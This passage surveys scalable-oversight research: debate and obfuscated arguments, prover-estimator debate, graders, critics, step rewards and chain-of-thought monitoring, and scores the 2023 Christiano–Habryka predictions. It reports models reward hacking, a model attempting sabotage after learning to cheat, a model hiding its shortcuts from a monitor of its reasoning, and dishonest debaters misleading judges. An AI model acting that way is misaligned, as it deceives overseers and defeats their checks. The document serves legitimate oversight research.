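Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work for long, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. Their more troubling examples came from physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They could build dishonest arguments like these for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones.

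A debater defending an answer can look for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer, then does the same with more subclaims. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent subclaims, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a false premise, but the debater doesn't know which one it is, so questioning the debater won't reveal it.

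For example, an argument might have 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one of them false. If the debate goes to a random step, the dishonest debater calls it certain and the honest one gives it a 99% chance of being true. In 99 cases out of 100, the step is true. The judge hears the same two numbers when an honest argument has 100 true steps and the dishonest debater pretends to believe that one is false. The table shows how likely random checking is to find a mistake, assuming the judge recognizes any false step they check.

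| Argument | False steps | Steps checked | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all needed | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 steps, all needed | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 steps, any 60 of which are enough | 41 | 5 | 93% |

The last argument is much easier to oversee, because it fails only if at least 41 of its steps are false, and mistakes that common are easy to find. Barnes and Christiano essentially concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or if it fails only when it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

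Real judges miss things, which makes the problem worse. One honest argument about physics had around 30 questions, with less than half the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at its leaves was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

They concluded that the earlier theorems had made them too optimistic. Nobody had expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that a model's own concepts would guide it quickly to the weak point of a huge argument. If the debaters are limited to P, like the judge, debate can only establish conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof that a debater can produce in full and a judge can check with the help of random choices. If there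 is enough computing power to check every step, debate adds little, because each side could write out its whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it all.

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also be an important limit on iterated amplification. An overseer who combines 100 subanswers, one of them wrong, has no better way of finding the wrong one than the judge does. The problem arises because an expert can be rightly 90% sure of something without being able to write out the reasons in steps that a layperson could check, and so can a model that has learned its own concepts from data. They began to consider whether people could instead learn to trust what models generalize from their training, without verifying each conclusion.

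### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Later theorists tried to exploit the gap between what a model can check and what a person can. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short when another AI judges the steps but impossibly long when written so that people can judge them. If the length of the human version grew as the fourth power of the AI version's, for instance, 10,000 steps would become 10¹⁶. The debaters would have to use the short version as a guide and expand only one path through the long one. Obfuscated arguments hinder the most natural designs for doing this, because a dishonest debater can easily give the honest one an impossible search.

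*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed what the honest opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the flaw.

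In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To restore that support, the dishonest prover would have to show that particular estimates are badly off, which it can't do because it built the argument without knowing where the mistake was.

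The same defense can make an honest prover lose. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator gives each one a probability of 99%, the conclusion gets only 37%, even though every estimate is nearly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion's probability much. The table compares an unstable argument with a stable one, again treating the steps as independent.

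| Argument | Every step certain | Every step at 99% | Every step at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps needed | 100% | 37% | Less than one in a billion |
| Any 60 of the 100 are enough | 100% | Almost 100% | More than 99.99% |

If a stable argument exists, an honest prover can win, and neither honest side needs vastly more computing power than its opponent. If none exists, a true claim may fail. This is safer than letting a false claim succeed, but it leaves a judge unable to confirm many true claims. Stability suits questions with many independent lines of evidence, such as whether a medicine lowers blood pressure. It is a poor fit for mathematical proofs, which one bad step can ruin, and for claims that a computer network is secure, which one hole makes false.

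Stability is one of three requirements that Irving lists, along with compactness and A-provability, which means that the prover must know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Without A-provability, almost any problem could count as stable if you rewrote it in an algebraic form that supplies endless independent evidence, even though the prover could not answer the resulting questions.

Alignment researchers disagreed about how much this result changed. One admired the technical work but did not think it should much alter anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten oversight by decomposition, and found the paper's title a little misleading. A reply argued that the result should be significant news for most people who had worried about the problem, unless they thought the honest estimator would need too much computation to be practical. The theorem shows that an efficient estimator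 exists, but not that training would produce one. The recursive decompositions of Yang, Srebro and Li have the same limitation.

Irving thinks the studies of scalable oversight since the original debate paper have too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more trials with people and for datasets built to provoke the problem. A judge's success on short questions with obvious flaws is not evidence for or against obfuscated arguments being a problem.

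### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated these issues for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. Irving was by then chief scientist of a new organization, Resolution, after working at several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute. They started by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised their hands higher the more strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky first said he expected that present human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align AI far more capable than people. Irving signaled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work was supposed to help, and afterward discussed scalable oversight in depth.

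Their starting point is less concerned with the details of decomposition than the 2018 exchange was. Even if a theorem about stable arguments were correct and useful, Yudkowsky could still doubt that any institution would apply it well enough, and in time, to systems trying to defeat it. Equally, an obfuscated argument that defeats one protocol doesn't show that the whole problem can't be solved.

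Christiano has become fairly pessimistic. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (November 2026) summarized Christiano's view as that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking (models scoring well without doing what people wanted) to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he hoped AI systems would work out the solution themselves.

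## How AI laboratories supervise hard tasks instead

Ordinary training already uses the better graders that Christiano expects to help for a while, but it does not use iterated amplification. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed iterated amplification, along with recursive reward modeling, among techniques "proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". OpenAI's book summarization project comes closest to an exception, but a program split the task and nobody distilled the result.

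Laboratories instead reward results that a program can check, have models grade other work against written criteria, train critics to find flaws, and monitor what models write while they reason. These methods still split some tasks into parts, more often to judge an answer than to produce one.

### Results that a program can check

In outcome-based training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training its reasoning model R1 this way, using simple rules to check whether a math answer was right or a program passed its tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that draws on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google also used human preference data and a curated collection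 of good solutions to mathematics problems.

Nobody has to tell the model how to divide a problem, and the reward depends only on the result. The model may work in stages or hand parts to sub-agents. In research at Anthropic, using sub-agents made solutions more effective but less aligned.

Formal proofs are a special case because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every line. Each line is a tiny leaf task, and if all the lines are valid, so is the conclusion. Even in an obfuscated argument with a million steps, a computer can check each one and find the flaw. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and the method doesn't work for questions nobody has formalized, such as what makes a transit system good.

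Rewarding results also teaches a model to cheat whenever cheating passes the check. Researchers taught one model about ways to cheat and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where it learned to use them. The model then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors in other settings.

### Graders with written criteria

When no program can check a result, developers can have another model grade it against written criteria. For a report comparing transit systems, they might list ten criteria, such as whether each cost estimate has a source and whether the report considers disruption during construction. The grader scores the report on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward.

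A list like this divides the judging into parts, but the model still writes the report in its own way, and no overseer chooses its subquestions. Adding up marks is also more forgiving than the rule in Ought's film-review experiment, where one weak step was enough to reject a claim. A report that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria earns 90% of the reward, even if the one it misses is whether the bridges can carry the trams. The report also loses nothing for a fault that no criterion covers. Leike and colleagues worried about the same gap in their 2018 proposal for grading a novel.

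Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is an early example of supervision with written criteria, and part of it resembles a round of amplification. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft according to a written principle and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers then teaches the model to produce in one call what had taken several. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices train a reward model.

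The first stage is probably the clearest surviving example of amplification's distillation in ordinary training. People write the principles, but the same procedure applies to every question, so nobody decides how to split a particular task.

Developers more often use distillation to make models that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of which contained long reasoning. The smaller models learned to write out similar reasoning, whereas X in the 2018 experiments learned to skip the intermediate questions. Iterated amplification would also use the smaller models as assistants to produce better examples for another round, which DeepSeek did not do.

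AI laboratories still split tasks most fully in graders that check facts. For example, Jain and colleagues built an assistant that checks sentences claim by claim. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate people who picked out quotations as evidence and explained their rating of each claim. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results and that every explanation cited evidence. Ought's evaluation game had a similar rule against invented quotations. To reach a final verdict on each sentence, the system ran the model 50 times, discarded outputs that failed the format check (leaving about 33 on average), and took the majority answer.

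This is a form of process-based supervision because the model learned each step from people's examples. It suits factual accuracy because a clear rule connects the accuracy of the parts to the accuracy of the whole. The team graded single sentences instead of whole responses because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them. Like the segment-by-segment checks on book summaries, this method can miss an important omission.

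### OpenAI moves from summaries to critiques

After the book project, OpenAI's alignment researchers looked for simpler ways to help people judge a model's work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The team later applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues published in 2024.

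Jan Leike explained the reasoning in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk he gave after leaving OpenAI. Judging an answer should be easier than producing one, and judging a criticism of it should be easier still. Training a model to point out flaws was among the simplest methods of scalable oversight, so the team wanted to see how far it could go. They chose bugs in code because finding them was a real task that was hard for people and that models were good at.

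Many of Ought's volunteers failed to find good ways to divide questions. A critic avoids this problem by reading the whole answer and picking out one place for a person to check. It thus proposes a leaf task without anyone building the decomposition tree. Leike thought the process could repeat, with further assistants helping people judge the critics, which is the basic idea of recursive reward modeling.

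To create training data, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. The critic was trained on human ratings of how helpful its comments were. It missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT. Leike roughly compared the improvement to using 30 times as much computation in a model's initial training. But the critic was tested on the same kind of inserted bugs that it was trained on.

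In a harder test, people had to tell correct programs from faulty ones that a model had written, without running the code or writing tests. Those helped by the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. Leike called the result a resounding "maybe". Jain and colleagues summarize the published CriticGPT results similarly, saying that the critic did better than individual people, but a person working with it did not do better than the critic alone.

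OpenAI also tried to make answers easier to check. It trained one model, the honest prover, to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier model. It trained a sneaky prover to convince the verifier of wrong solutions, and the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each of the honest prover's solutions became faster and more accurate, whereas ordinary training for correct answers made people's judgments less accurate.

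The honest prover trained this way solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answers right. Leike thought the team had made an obvious mistake by using the same text for the model's thinking and its checkable solution. The model could instead think freely and then write a clear solution. That would probably recover some of the lost ability, but the solution would be an argument for the answer and not necessarily a record of how the model found it.

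### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization, another project from Leike's time at OpenAI, did not use decomposition. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure how much the strong model outperforms it. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are.

The strong models did noticeably better than their teachers on a range of language tasks, but they barely improved on them when learning which of two responses was better, the judgment that matters most for training on human feedback. Leike considered this some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not keep working as models surpass the people rating them, though he noted that people differ from small models.

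Leike later worked on the same problem at Anthropic. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, AI agents proposed and tested their own methods. A method's score was the share of the gap between teacher and student that it closed. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the student to 70% has closed half the gap.

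According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on methods from earlier research and closed 23% of the gap. The Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of research, for about $18,000. But the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had.

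This project used outcome-based supervision for alignment research. Because results could be scored, Anthropic did not have to judge every idea or divide the research into steps that people could check. The score could not measure whether the method would work on a production model, so the researchers needed a separate test. The tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy have no such score.

### Rewarding each step

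Training on reasoning steps is closer to factored cognition, because someone judges each step. The best-known case for it is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, including Leike. People labeled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and a solution's score was the probability that all of its steps were correct.

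The team then used this score to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when the choice was made using a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues also argued that rewarding steps people approve of should make a model's reasoning easier to understand. In their experiment, they used the step scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

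DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when training R1, then abandoned the method. It found that steps are hard to define outside narrow kinds of problem, and that checking whether a step is correct is hard to automate and too slow to do by hand. A model trained against a step grader also learned to exploit the grader. Because DeepSeek could reliably check final answers, it had little reason to supervise the steps as well.

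Google found a different danger when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

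If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That supports Google's explanation that pressure on the written reasoning caused the change, though one small run gives only a rough idea of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

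Lightman and colleagues' labelers judged whether each step was correct, and a model can't easily meet that standard by leaving a step out. Google penalized reasoning that revealed bad behavior, and a model can avoid that penalty either by behaving better or by revealing less. Google's result therefore does not show that step rewards in mathematics are a mistake, but a model can respond in the same two ways to any process-based supervision that penalizes it for revealing bad behavior.

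### Reading the reasoning without grading it

Many researchers therefore prefer to monitor a model's reasoning without rewarding or punishing it. One model reads the reasoning another writes as it works and flags anything suspicious for people or automated systems to handle. OpenAI found that GPT-4o could catch cheating by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, and that reading the reasoning worked far better than reading only the actions and outputs.

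OpenAI also tried adding the monitor's judgment to the reward. A little of this pressure made the model more capable and better behaved, but with enough of it, the model learned to hide its intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz generalized this into a rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

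Monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal differences that a grader of results would miss because the outputs look equally good. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape the behavior of future models. In some cases it avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and in others it recognized the possibility and went ahead anyway.

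People can inspect the written steps, as they could a tree of subquestions, but nobody designed them for that. The model can see the whole problem throughout, and a step may make sense only to a reader who has followed everything before it. The earlier tests of faithfulness showed that a model's answer may also depend on things it never writes down.

Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. A model with that much control could more easily keep a bad plan out of its visible reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something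 has gone wrong.

### Ought builds a product

Ought stayed closer to factored cognition than the large laboratories did. By August 2022 it had ten people and was building Elicit, a research assistant. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, describes Elicit's design as supervising reasoning processes instead of outcomes, and calls it "an implementation of factored cognition".

Elicit's smallest questions, like those in the placebo recipe, often concerned a single paragraph, so a person could check the answer by reading that paragraph. Literature reviews suit this approach because the same questions come up in thousands of papers, so a good way of splitting a question can be reused many times.

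Ought wanted AI to be as useful for open-ended questions about policy or the distant future as for tasks with clear feedback. It believed that supervising the process would help with such questions in the short run and with alignment in the long run. It called this a product-driven approach to alignment but had not decided how to fund it. It was experimenting with donations from researchers who used Elicit and considering more commercial products.

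Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Elicit bought Ought's intellectual property, took on most of its staff and raised $9 million. Ought's board, which included Christiano, said that a separate company could raise money and grow, and that the sale made financial sense for Ought because it held a stake in Elicit. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years.

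These reasons concern money and scale, so the move is not evidence that factored cognition had failed. But the field lost the organization that had done the most to test whether people could solve problems in small pieces. A company selling a research assistant has much more reason to find ways of splitting tasks that work for its customers than to find out where splitting fails.

### When no expert can judge the whole answer

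Some tasks are hard to split up but still require knowledge that no single person has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a method for evaluating AI systems on these tasks. It relies on specialists to rule out wrong answers, which they may be able to do even when they can't give the right one. A cardiologist, for instance, might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease.

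Suppose each question has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The method picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the diagnosis in their field. A "yes" supplies the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and with enough of these the researchers can estimate how often an AI system is right, using

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where K is the number of options and q is how often the system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out.

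If the system avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so choosing that option 10% of the time implies that the system is wrong about 30% of the time.

Ruling out an option gives less information than knowing the answer. To estimate 70% accuracy as precisely as 100 known correct answers would, the researchers need about 386 rejections with four options, and over 1,200 with ten. The estimate also depends on the specialists being reliable. If they wrongly rejected the correct diagnosis in their own field 10% of the time, a system with 70% accuracy would appear to be about 64% accurate.

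Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical questions, among others. They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automated search for better ways of organizing AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. No specialist had to solve a whole problem, and nobody had to break one into subquestions.

The method divides the possible answers among people instead of dividing the reasoning. It needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct, and a specialist for each option, so it would not help someone judge an original transit design. It is also better at measuring a system than at checking a particular answer. In the example above, learning that the system avoided the ruled-out diagnosis raises the chance that its answer is right from 70% to only 78%.

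### Helping raters without splitting the task

Laboratories still depend on human judgment to decide which graders and monitors to trust, so giving people better help still matters. Shi and colleagues tested one form of help that did not split the question into parts. Claude Sonnet proposed up to three answers to a question, each with a short explanation, and people chose one or wrote their own. The answers appeared in random order, with no indication of the model's confidence.

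On the questions that Sonnet had got wrong by itself, committees of raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with help. The result was slightly better for the assistant that split questions into subtasks, although that assistant used a different model. Raters often chose wrongly even when a correct alternative was on the screen. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one.

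Another option is to have people and models work separately and then choose between their answers. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and unaided committees were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so a perfect way of choosing would reach 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using the better source.

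Other forms of assistance have not solved the problem that decomposition was meant to solve. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that the question of which tasks can usefully be split, and how to preserve the purpose of oversight in the subtasks, "remains open". They think overseeing systems more capable than people may require evidence, tests or checkable subtasks for answers that people could not have produced themselves. They cite the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling for this idea.

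## Predictions about decomposition compared with what happened

Supporters and critics of decomposition made several predictions before anyone could test them on capable language models. None had a deadline or an agreed measure, so scoring them takes some judgment. They are still useful evidence, because nobody could adjust them afterward to fit the results.

### Cheap splits and deeper trees

The 2018 amplification paper predicted that learning to split a task would usually be much easier than learning to solve it. The prediction has been fairly accurate for models that split tasks to get more done. Training on about 1,000 recorded runs made Qwen3-8B noticeably better at managing recursive calls, even on tasks unlike its training examples.

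That number understates the resources needed to train a model to split tasks. Qwen3-8B could already write code and answer simple questions, and a much larger model had produced the runs it imitated. A fair test would use equal resources to train two copies of one model, one to split tasks and the other to answer directly, and compare the results.

The prediction has been less accurate when tasks are split to help someone check an answer. When people judged two ways of dividing a program just by looking at them, they picked the more helpful one about half the time. Wen and colleagues therefore had to learn which divisions helped by watching people repair programs, which is an expensive way to collect training data. GPT-5-mini easily split questions about deception into subtasks, but some of the subtasks were irrelevant, such as those about gardening.

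In 2020, Ought hoped that deeper trees would let people reliably judge a wider range of claims. Nobody has since run the depth-5 trees it had in mind, so the idea remains untested for human judges. The nearest recent evidence comes from recursive language models, which do tasks instead of judging arguments. Extra levels of calls helped GPT-5 greatly on one task but not consistently on others, and they often hurt weaker models. These results give no reason to expect that depth helps in general.

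### The 2023 exchange between Christiano and Habryka

The most detailed predictions come from a discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023). The post argued that ARC Evals (now METR), which tested models for dangerous abilities, should publish more of what it learned. Part of its argument was that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

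Christiano had in mind systems such as Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model a goal and had it choose and carry out one step at a time. At each step, the model does what it predicts a person would approve of, given the goal, so developers don't have to define a measurable target that the model could learn to game. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models, which he thought would be less likely to deceive them.

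Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that AI would develop this way. He said that Auto-GPT did not really work and that splitting tasks improved performance on almost nothing. Training on human feedback already rewarded short answers, which pushed models to plan internally. He expected developers to train agents end to end by placing them in complicated environments and rewarding them for results. He thought this was the fastest way to build agents and one of the worst ways to make them easy to align.

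Both were willing to bet, although Christiano noted that they would first have to make their disagreement measurable. The table gives their main predictions and how each stood in late 2026.

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between immediate answers and answers reached with chain of thought, tools or decomposition will grow | Christiano | Right |
| End-to-end optimization will make at most a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
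| Developers will do more end-to-end training, with large effects | Habryka | Right |
| There is a 50% chance that context-hiding decomposition will obviously help about as much as chain of thought | Christiano | True for some long inputs, but not in general |
| Models trained end to end will keep using steps that look understandable to people | Christiano | Mostly right |
| Chain of thought will become less faithful, and internal reasoning will take over | Habryka | Partly right on faithfulness, but internal reasoning has not taken over |

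### Training made a large difference

Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than the effect of training on human feedback. Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that it would make a big difference.

Habryka was right. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported results for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked solutions. The rewards depended on whether its final answers were correct and in the required format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. That is far more than a marginal difference, and rewarding checkable results has since become a standard part of training at the leading laboratories.

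But Christiano was right about where much of the gain would appear. He had expected the gap between immediate answers and reasoned ones to widen, and it did. R1-Zero learned to write much longer chains of thought before answering, so the training made step-by-step reasoning more valuable. In 2023, the two had treated end-to-end training and visible reasoning largely as competing approaches, but developers used the training to improve the reasoning.

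DeepSeek's result also counts against one of Christiano's supporting arguments. He thought models learned to reason in steps almost entirely by copying human reasoning, not through reinforcement learning that taught them new strategies. R1-Zero had seen human reasoning in its initial training data, but reinforcement learning made it much better at using that reasoning.

Christiano's post also suggested that agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Serious reward hacking appeared first, as when OpenAI found o3-mini cheating. But Christiano was describing agents that imitate steps people would approve of, whereas developers went on to reward agents for results. One commenter had warned that imitation would not be enough if another model scored the agent's proposed actions, because the agent might learn to exploit the scorer. DeepSeek later had a similar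 problem when it trained a model using a grader that scored individual steps.

### Hiding context helped in some places

In context-hiding decomposition, whoever answers a subquestion cannot see the rest of the problem. This is the part of the exchange closest to factored cognition. Habryka distinguished it from prompting a model to think more productively, and said he knew of no reasonably natural task where creating a separate process for a subproblem worked better than good prompting.

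Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to act in it. Voyager did much better than Auto-GPT, and removing parts of the surrounding program made it perform worse. Habryka accepted it as a good example. But the commenter had changed the question slightly, from separate processes for subproblems to scaffolding, which means any program built around a model. Voyager is good evidence that scaffolding can help, but it provides little evidence about the effect of hiding context.

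The evidence on hiding context is mixed. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, answering subquestions in separate contexts improved accuracy only about a third as much as chain of thought did. On long inputs, where one model has to interpret thousands of lines, separate calls have sometimes produced very large gains. Christiano had allowed for this, saying he had no strong view about more complex decompositions "unless context length is a serious limitation".

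A single forecast of 50% is almost impossible to mark right or wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The forecast mainly shows that in 2023 a founder of the field thought a central part of factored cognition was as likely as not to give models a clear advantage. He did not give odds on whether the pieces would be easier for people to check.

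### Steps that people can still read

Christiano expected that even models trained end to end on task performance would reason in steps that were "superficially human-comprehensible", break tasks into understandable pieces, and use tools built for people. This has been one of his better predictions. In 2026, laboratories still monitored what their models wrote while reasoning, and people could usually follow how coding agents divided their work.

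The word "superficially" is important because a person can understand every sentence of a model's reasoning without learning what decided the answer. Google's accidental penalty made a model more likely to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, but the reasoning was still ordinary, readable text. The prediction can therefore be right even if people learn less from the steps than they think.

Habryka predicted that chain of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that the reasoning would move inside the model. Christiano partly agreed. He thought this would happen for questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer more of them without writing out steps, but he expected models to still need visible steps for harder questions.

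A commenter later argued in the same discussion that Habryka's prediction was largely wrong, because studies had found that models were bad at combining even two facts without writing anything down. For example, a model might have to work out who directed a film and then name the director's birthplace. Another commenter replied that models can solve many difficult problems when they have to answer immediately, and need visible reasoning only for the hardest ones.

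Christiano's version fits both observations. It also suggests that an overseer who reads a model's reasoning is more likely to see how the model solved a hard problem than why it gave a misleading answer to an easy one. The model may have to write out its reasoning for a task at the limit of its ability, but it may need no written steps for a simple deception.

### Would an opaque system be cheaper?

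Decomposition could work as its supporters hope and still be outcompeted by other methods. AI researcher Ivan Vendrov and others have argued that equally powerful opaque systems may be easier to build. If so, developers who insist on splitting tasks will fall behind those who don't, even if splitting tasks makes systems safer.

In the 2023 discussion, the commenter who brought up Voyager agreed that end-to-end training could produce a better agent, but thought training was so expensive that for many tasks somebody would first "hack together some scaffold monstrosity" that worked passably well. Running a model many times can compete with training a better one. The commenter expected this approach to become less competitive eventually, especially for insights that draw on a large body of information, which are hard to reach by dividing up the work.

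Habryka suspected that scaffolding looked attractive mainly because outsiders had no way to train the best models. He thought that if OpenAI wanted an agent to do something well, it would use a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps a little scaffolding. Another commenter thought that once agents could compete economically, developers would have strong reasons to optimize them further, which could remove whatever made them easy to understand.

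A simple calculation shows why both sides could be right. Suppose training a system to do a task directly costs F, and each use then costs c. A system that splits the task needs no special training but costs s per use, where s is greater than c. If they perform equally well, training is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds

F / (s − c).

GPT-5 cost about $0.14 per question on the OOLONG test by itself and $0.43 as a recursive language model. If a $10 million training run could give the direct system the same accuracy as the recursive one, it would pay for itself after about 34 million questions. A small company may never ask that many, but a large laboratory could reach that number easily. (The training cost is invented, and GPT-5 alone was less accurate on the test.)

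Few experiments compare the resources that different methods need to reach the same performance. The 2018 puzzle experiments come closest. In them, amplification performed nearly as well as training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. That is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought would make the approach fail. However, every puzzle came with a perfect rule for splitting it into subquestions, which real tasks lack.

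Splitting a task can even save money when a weaker model does some of the work, as in Lin's system for coding and search. But those savings came from using a cheaper assistant, not from making the work easier to oversee.

None of these comparisons includes the cost of having people check the pieces, the cost that matters most for oversight. It was one reason DeepSeek gave up on rewarding individual steps. When a program can check the final answer at almost no cost, paying people to inspect the steps is hard to justify on performance alone. For tasks without such a program, the cheap alternative is a proxy, and it is hard to compare costs at equal performance because nobody can measure performance reliably.

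### Christiano's plan in 2023

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that Christiano was relatively optimistic about iterated amplification and cared more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. He also thought that even if amplification turned out not to be the answer, it would probably share subproblems with whatever mattered later. That prediction has held up, since laboratories now work on step grading and on models that help judge other models.

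Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, as he explained in *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*. He still favored amplification's basic loop. In the 2023 discussion, he said the obvious approach was to use chain of thought and decomposition to improve a model's performance, then distill the result back into the model. He added that for about seven years, using language model agents to give feedback in training had seemed to him the easiest path to safety.

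But he no longer favored pure imitation for the distillation step. He thought it had a very good chance of being uncompetitive, because imitation hurts performance and introduces strange artifacts. He preferred what he called process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores a proposed action without waiting to see its consequences. The overseer might first read a justification, follow a debate or consult AI assistants. For example, a model that proposed a transit plan would be rewarded based on how good the overseer judged the plan to be, not on the number of passengers ten years later.

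Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation and much more likely to be competitive, cutting the chance of a fatal disadvantage by perhaps 30%. He still saw a good chance that it would fall short and that developers would then need new techniques or have to use outcomes carefully. This prediction was more accurate than his guess about marginal differences. Developers did turn to outcomes, but mostly because the method worked, not as a cautious last resort.

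### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He thinks the laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

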